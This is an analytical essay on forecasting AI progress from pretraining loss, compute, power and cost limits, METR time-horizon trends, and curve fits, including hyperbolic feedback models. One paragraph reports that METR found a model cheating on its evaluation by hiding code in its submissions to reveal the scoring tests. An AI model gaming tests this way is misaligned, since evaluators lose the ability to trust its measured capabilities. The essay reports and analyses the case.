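Loss has no fixed relation to usefulness, and a fall of a few percent can separate a model that writes broken programs from one that writes working ones. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, while loss has fallen much more slowly. The scaling formula also describes only one way of training models, and researchers keep finding better ones. Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic, said in a podcast that scaling laws are empirical regularities, "not laws of the universe". He would bet on them continuing but wasn't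 certain (Willison, 2024).

### The loss data of 2026

By the end of 2024, many people thought pretraining would bring little further improvement. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that for a year the leading companies had released smaller models that performed surprisingly well, but no larger ones that were dramatically better.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argues that developers should use loss as a shared way to measure progress and decide when to slow down. Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February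 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is about four to ten times, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

More compute alone is unlikely to explain this fall. With the exponent from 2020, a fall of 0.156 from about 0.88 would require roughly 50 times more compute within a year. That exponent comes from web text, and code may follow a steeper law, but even an exponent twice as large would require about seven times more compute, still well above the usual growth. By the same calculation, OpenAI's base models before 2026 improved as if compute had grown only 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, which is below the usual growth.

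In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that fits both halves. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, on chips it had bought in the meantime. OpenAI's president had described the model that arrived around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep line since February is partly a one-time catch-up, and extending it far into the future would be a mistake.

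The measurement might also be faulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that any of this explains the shape.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied to OpenAI on December 4 with the losses of Anthropic's Claude models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). The two companies test on different text, so only the slopes are comparable. Claude's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. An internal model reached 0.225 in November 2026, so the pace since April has been about 0.043 a year, about twice as fast as before. This overstates the change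 a little, because the dates of the older models include the delay before their release.

Pretraining sped up at both companies, so the speedup is unlikely to be purely an artifact. But the increase was twofold at Anthropic and sevenfold at OpenAI, which suggests that much of the bend in OpenAI's trend comes from its own slow years.

### What loss leaves out

After pretraining, companies train their models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Loss measures the model before this stage. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

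| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was weaker than o3 even though its base model was clearly better.

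The timing doesn't match either. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its index to early 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Then in 2026 OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but the index did not speed up nearly as much. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. A model with a better base might predict each next token more accurately and still gain less from thinking at length. This is only a hypothesis, but anyone forecasting abilities from loss will need to explain the mismatch.

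### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

In his 2024 forecast, Aschenbrenner expects AI progress to come from three sources. Physical compute and algorithmic progress each contribute half an order of magnitude a year. The third source is what he calls "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. He doesn't estimate how much unhobbling contributes in total.

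We can add algorithmic progress to growth in physical compute if it works like extra compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a shift in the curve that relates training compute to capability. A better method moves the curve to the left, so developers reach the same capability with, say, a third of the compute. If the shift is the same everywhere on the curve, effective compute is physical compute times the efficiency gain, and the two add on a logarithmic scale.

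As far as anyone can tell, training compute has kept to the trend of half an order of magnitude a year. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the trend predicts about 3 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, and Grok 4, released that month, used somewhat more. For December 2026 the trend predicts 1.5 × 10²⁷, about 75 times as much as GPT-4. Someone may have trained a model of that size, but most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, under five times as much as GPT-4, and some of those were among the best in the world when they came out.

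Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Aschenbrenner uses a rate of about 3.2 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, lists three similar estimates: a halving of the required compute every eight months from Epoch AI (2.8 times a year), about four times a year from Amodei, and about three from a study by Gundlach and colleagues. These estimates are close to one another but very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of Epoch AI's figure, gives a range of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time. Over four years, training would become between four and five times as efficient at the slow end of that range and 17 million times as efficient at the fast end.

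Adding growth in computing power to algorithmic progress may count some progress twice. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help more in larger runs. In his invented example, a technique saves about 10% in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would then come from scaling up, and that part would fade if runs stopped growing. He guesses that the effect is small when a company measures its progress every few months, but says companies would have to publish more data to settle the question.

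**Unhobbling** turned out to matter most, at least at OpenAI. In 2024, Aschenbrenner cited as evidence GPT-4's success rate on a set of METR's tasks, which had risen from 5% for the raw model to nearly 40% with further training and better tools. He also argued that models would gain a great deal from thinking for longer, and three months after his essay OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to do so. Mowshowitz read the loss data as showing that the pretraining of GPT-5.2 was hardly better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Some of this was a choice, since a company that finds a more efficient method can use it to make a cheaper model instead of a better one.

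Aschenbrenner was therefore right about several things that he could not have derived from his graph. The only component he did not quantify accounted for much of the progress, while the two he did quantify produced little visible gain in OpenAI's base models until 2026. His conclusion that AI would soon do AI research looks considerably more plausible than it did in 2024. Davidson writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI is already much better at such research than he had realized, and is improving faster. But when a forecast comes true for reasons that its arithmetic left out, that arithmetic deserves less trust in future forecasts.

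### What remains of arguments built on compute alone

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has become the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that a model's loss is therefore a better guide to its abilities than its total training compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single run. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found the opposite for the years up to 2023, attributing more of the progress to increased compute than to better algorithms.

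*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the statement about 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic isn't hiding a large second stage of training. But the statement covers only *most* of the models released in 2026. In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about AI hardware, notes that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed 10²⁶ operations.

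The ability that a given number of training operations produces has changed a lot within two or three years. This greatly weakens two common arguments that assume it is stable. One infers the date of human-level AI from the date when training runs will reach a certain size. The other holds that progress must stall when companies can no longer afford bigger runs. Laws that use training operations as a threshold have the same problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering that to 10²⁵.

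Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. Forecasters may therefore do better to track a company's total computing capacity, of which the final training run uses only a part. Todd mentions that the price of renting chips might be rising, as one would expect if better algorithms made each chip more valuable faster than factories could add supply.

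People disagree most about what happens if total computing capacity stops growing while AI systems do more of the research. Some economists expect a shortage of compute for experiments to limit progress however much research labor AI provides. Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strong form of this view, since extra labor from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of research without hitting such a limit. He says the limit could still appear later, which he always found more plausible. If he is right, the supply of chips and electricity will matter even though single training runs have become a poor measure.

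### Power, chips and money

A campus that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can hold 400,000 or more of the Nvidia chips that went on sale in 2024 and 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicts that the first campuses of this size for a single AI company will be complete in 2026, and that the recent trend in training compute will last until then.

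Chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so for training compute to keep growing 4.5 times a year until 2030 without longer runs, power would have to grow 3.2 times a year. Starting from such a campus, the power needed for one training run would rise from one gigawatt in 2026 to about 105 gigawatts in 2030. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Gillin (2026) reports in *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* that US data centers of all kinds used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and that forecasters expect this share to triple by 2028. That would be a huge expansion for a power grid, but far too slow to sustain this trend.

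The money would run out at about the same time. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $50 billion, including its chips. With computing speed per dollar improving by 30% a year, the investment behind a single training run would have to grow 3.5-fold each year, reaching about $7 trillion in 2030. That is almost ten times the $750 billion that Gillin reports the five largest cloud companies will spend on data centers in 2026.

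Installing new chips also takes time. Nvidia announced one of its next large systems for 2027, but Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects companies to finish only a fraction of the installations in 2028 and most of them in 2029. Companies must divide whatever they install among training, experiments and customers, and they need somewhere to build. Gillin cites a survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centers in their communities, and counts more than 130 protests. Some companies hope to avoid the shortage of land and power by putting data centers in orbit, but they could not launch enough by 2030 to supply another hundred gigawatts.

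The compute used in the largest training runs can probably grow for a few more years, particularly at companies whose recent models used far less than a gigawatt campus could provide. Growing 4.5 times a year until 2030 would require budgets and power plants that nobody has planned. Once spending stops rising faster than the economy, better chips alone would double training compute about every two and a half years instead of every six months. Forecasts of when AI will complete tasks of a given length shift by years if they account for this slowdown.

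## Choosing the curve: exponential, S-shaped or faster than exponential

Forecasters have fitted exponentials, S-curves and faster-than-exponential curves to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI models complete with a 50% success rate. Enough models have since come out to test the early fits. The best-known S-curve failed almost immediately, and the original exponential proved too slow. It is much harder to say whether growth sped up once or is still speeding up.

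### How METR builds the series

METR uses tasks that a program can score automatically, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled people with about five years of experience to do most of these tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. Each AI model attempts every task six times.

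For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, and has nothing to do with S-shaped progress over time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

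The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon is partly an average over tasks a model reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR takes the models that were the best available at release and fits a straight line to log h against release date. The slope gives the doubling time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

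In January 2026 METR replaced some tasks and added others, which raised the total from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times before and after the change.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
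| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row changes so little partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The choice of tasks matters, since the new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. But the starting date matters more. On the same chart, extrapolating from 2024 predicts almost five times as much growth over the next year as extrapolating from 2019.

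### The series outgrows its tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest AI time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Five weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about two years of progress on the seven-month trend. METR had very few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do, so success or failure on a handful of them changed the estimate a lot. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

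Cheating by models made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. Its estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the runs in which it cheated.

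In November, METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is at the top of Cotra's January range and about twice what she calculated the long-run trend would give by the end of 2026.

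### Objections to the measure

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that no single length of time separates what AI can do from what it can't, because models still fail at some things that take a person seconds. In reply, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other benchmarks and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, competition mathematics and software, doubling every two to six months. Fast growth is therefore probably not peculiar to METR's own tasks. But a program can check the answers in all three fields, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Marcus and Davis are right that AI has no single time horizon, though a series of measurements for one kind of task can still be informative.

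Other critics doubt METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. METR agrees that its times are probably too long, but attributes this to hiring people who, like new employees or freelancers, don't know the project.

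The effect of an error in METR's task times depends on whether the error grows with task length. If METR's people took three times as long as a professional would on every task, all the horizons would be three times too long, but the slope of the line would stay the same. At one doubling every seven months, correcting the error would delay any milestone by 11 months. An error that grows with task length matters more because it changes the slope. If the true time were proportional to METR's estimate raised to the power 0.8, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.5 months. This kind of error is hard to rule out because, in the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

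Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, so part of the growth between them may come from this easier range. But that range can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve over the following year.

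The hardest question is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and include everything needed to finish them, and METR found that models do worse on messier ones. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes tests in which AI-written code often passed automatic checks but very rarely passed manual review. In a separate trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models probably sped developers up, although it no longer considered the trial's design reliable. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current models, but it shows that models with a one-hour horizon didn't save experienced developers time.

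The November update tested judgment directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model through trial and error on code and mathematics because a program can check each attempt. They have no comparable way to train it to choose a good research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong.

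### The S-curve of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by the Wharton team of Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, forecasts a plateau. It fits an S-curve to 15 models that led the field when they were released. Growth on that curve was fastest at the midpoint, June 6, 2025, and has slowed since.

They did not emphasize the ceiling, but we can estimate it. On METR's old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4's was 109 minutes in July. A horizon of about 100 minutes at the curve's midpoint implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

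With errors measured in minutes, their S-curve fits the 15 models far better than METR's exponential does. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for the exponential, which means a typical error of about 5 minutes rather than 18. But METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, not to the horizon in minutes. The following example shows how much the scale matters.

| Model | Horizon, old tasks | Assumed miss | Squared error, in minutes | Squared error, in natural logarithms |
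|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 100% too high | 29 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 minutes | 10% too high | 299 | 0.009 |

When a curve is fitted to the raw minutes, a 10% miss on the newest model adds ten times as much squared error as a miss by a factor of two on GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss adds about 50 times as much as the other. A fit to the raw minutes therefore follows the last few models and almost ignores the rest. From April to November 2025, the record rose from 94 minutes to 109, 138 and 173, which is close to a straight line on ordinary axes, like the middle of an S-curve.

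Measuring the error in minutes may suit someone who wants to predict next month's record to within half an hour. But a claim that growth is no longer exponential is about the *percentage* growth rate, and four models within seven months provide little evidence about that rate. Ge and colleagues also tested their curves on the same models they had used to fit them, because there were so few. They acknowledge both problems and say they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

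The curve was out of date when the paper appeared. The paper is dated February 9, 2026, but its data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Seven weeks before that date, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, well above the implied ceiling. Eleven days after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR had switched to its new tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but even an increase of that size would raise the ceiling only to about five hours.

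The paper's more interesting model splits ability into two parts:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is what it gains from training to reason step by step. Both follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast nearly matches METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. METR's November update shows no such plateau.

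The paper's general argument holds up better than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints produces a curve that grows exponentially at first and ends in a plateau. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add, so before the first midpoint, three such S-curves together grow about three times as fast as one alone. As each levels off, the total growth rate falls to about twice that of a single curve, then to the same rate, and then to zero.

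The theorem also shows that, on a logarithmic chart, the product bends steadily downward once the first component levels off. The line stays straight only if new components begin to contribute about as fast as the old ones fade. In the formula for h, reasoning is such a late contributor, because γ₂r adds almost nothing to the 1 beside it until reasoning has improved a good deal. Stacked S-curves can therefore explain METR's data, but a forecaster who expects a plateau has to argue that no further breakthrough will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to people who know the field.

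### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Holding back later models is one way to avoid testing a curve on the data used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to the models released up to some date and measured how badly each curve predicted the models that followed. It repeated the test through the rest of the data, adding one model to the fit each time. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

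Because Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizons first, a straight line in its test stands for exponential growth in hours.

| Curve | Formula for the score y | Meaning for METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Exponential growth |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Two exponentials, possibly with a jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet | Exponential growth that changes pace at most once |
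| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Percentage growth rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Percentage growth rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Percentage growth rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Percentage growth itself rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

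Epoch AI ran the test on four measures: METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models scored higher from the start and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

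On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

The three measures that did speed up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated. METR's results on judgment, published seven months later, somewhat support that warning.

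The test also doesn't check the decision to draw two lines, although hiding later data does check the slope of each line fairly. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had been important. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known where to split the data, and no forecaster today knows where the next split will be. The result is still useful, because a split with a known cause is more believable than a bend found by trying many dates.

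Epoch AI could not tell which kind of acceleration it had found, because several of the steeper curves predicted well on each measure. A one-time increase in the growth rate and a growth rate that keeps rising look much the same for a year or two, but they give very different forecasts over five years.

Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the units. A model that gains ten points a year on the Epoch index is improving linearly by that measure, but the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours, may be growing exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, where each unit represents the same amount, so nobody can say whether capability itself grows exponentially. I.Q. points have the same problem. This is a strong objection to claims about intelligence in general, but a weaker one to a forecast that AI will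 complete month-long programming tasks by some date, because that forecast is about task length, which is the quantity being measured.

### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

Von Foerster's population curve of 1960 shows how a hyperbolic forecast can fail. He and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted it to estimates covering about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

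Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a simple hyperbola. N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which the paper gives as Friday, November 13, 2026. On that day the world had a little over 8 billion people.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
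| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

The formula predicted population well for thirty years. The actual population was 13% higher than predicted in 1975, and the formula was off by 6% in 1990. Few AI forecasts have passed an out-of-sample test nearly as long.

The formula's failure showed much earlier in the growth rate than in the total. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell to under 1%, while the formula's rate kept rising. The total stayed close to the curve for so long because the actual growth rate had started above the formula's. Anyone testing a faster-than-exponential forecast should therefore plot the growth rate as well as the level.

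The usual explanation for the hyperbola is a feedback loop in which more people come up with more ideas, and the resulting technology feeds more people. The loop broke because people who became richer and better educated chose to have fewer children, so better technology stopped producing faster population growth. The world had not run out of food or ideas. Biological limits would have ended this growth soon afterward anyway. For the population to grow by 14% a year, as the formula required in 2020, every woman of childbearing age would have had to give birth about every 20 months.

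### The feedback argument for AI

A month before von Foerster's date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, observed that hyperbolic growth was back, "this time as a hypothesis about software". They model the feedback loop between AI and AI research with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. λ measures how much more progress extra labor brings, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

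dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β,

where c is a constant.

If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If it is negative, percentage growth slows down, because ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds labor. If it is positive, growth is hyperbolic. Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work, so ε is 0.39. If software quality initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity after about 17 months. They use these numbers only as an illustration, and in the earlier work the infinity marks the point where the model breaks down. The shape of the curve depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If β were 1.5, for example, percentage growth would slow down.

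If every improvement takes some fixed time to put into use, however short, the model still grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

The main evidence that the loop has started is METR's study of Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. That earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, and so most of the speedup that Epoch AI found, which makes this a further speedup.

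METR based its main public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

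METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

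A small experiment offers similar evidence. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But this was one well-defined task, and research also involves deciding what to work on.

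Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising as models improve, so the twofold estimate doesn't establish it, even if the estimate is right. If the rate doubled once and then stayed constant, the result would be a steeper straight line on a logarithmic chart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out the case where the rate keeps rising and finds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, which one year of data can't show.

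Davidson examines each link in the loop separately and thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow the loop. He thinks some of the recent speedup came without extra effort, because reinforcement learning made progress easier. He now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he did before, but considers an accelerating loop only moderately more likely. Examining the links separately is useful because the population curve failed at one link while the others still worked.

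### How long it takes to detect acceleration

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell a growth rate that keeps rising from a constant one. In their model, progress comes in separate improvements that each multiply software quality by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays the same if the growth rate is constant, but feedback shortens it with each improvement.

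Suppose each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ. After k improvements, the next wait is shorter than the constant-growth forecast by about kℓ on a logarithmic scale. The first few waits are almost useless as evidence, because random variation swamps such small differences. Later waits carry much more information, and the total evidence after n of them is roughly the sum of the squares of kℓ, or ℓ²n³/3. The observer needs this sum to reach 4z², where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error in either direction. The number of improvements needed is therefore about

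n = (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3).

In their model, ℓ is ε times the logarithm of the factor by which each improvement multiplies quality. With ε at 0.39 and the same starting pace as before, the formula gives these average times.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Months until the observer can tell | Months until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
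| 10% | 29 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| 100% | 8 | 16.8 | 19.0 |

The last row is rough because the formula is accurate only for small improvements. An observer who sees many small improvements can detect the acceleration with about ten months left, compared with about two months for one who sees only doublings.

These times are optimistic because they assume an observer who knows the original rate and the size of ε exactly and sees every improvement when it happens. Real observers have to estimate the original rate from noisy scores, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how uncertain such estimates can be. The public also sees mostly finished models, each combining many improvements, so its situation is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

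Data on unreleased models can help distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the company's unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, ruled out that explanation. Outsiders can include such data only if companies disclose them.

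## Deciding how far ahead to project, and with what error

The further a forecaster extends an exponential curve, the more a small error in its growth rate distorts the projection. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 35-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold. METR's time horizons have doubled roughly every seven months or every four, depending on where the fit starts.

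The gap looks smaller if the forecaster predicts a date instead of a level. A 35-fold increase takes three years at the slower pace and about 21 months at the faster one. Two people who disagree 15-fold about where AI will be in three years may therefore disagree by only 15 months about when it will reach a given point. Dates are therefore safer to forecast, but the trend could stop before it reaches the target, and an error bar on the doubling time doesn't cover that possibility.

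### Forecasts tested on older technologies

AI series are too short for a long test of extrapolation, but other technologies have longer records. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the inflation-adjusted unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over spans of 10 to 39 years. They repeatedly picked a past date, fitted a rule to the data up to then, and compared its forecasts with what happened. The rules included a generalized Moore's Law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production.

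Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two rules coincide when production grows exponentially, as the engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, and production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and the two rules' errors were usually similar in size and direction. The data contain too few cases where production stopped growing exponentially to show which rule to trust when that happens. AI forecasters most need guidance for that case, because spending on AI cannot keep multiplying at its recent pace.

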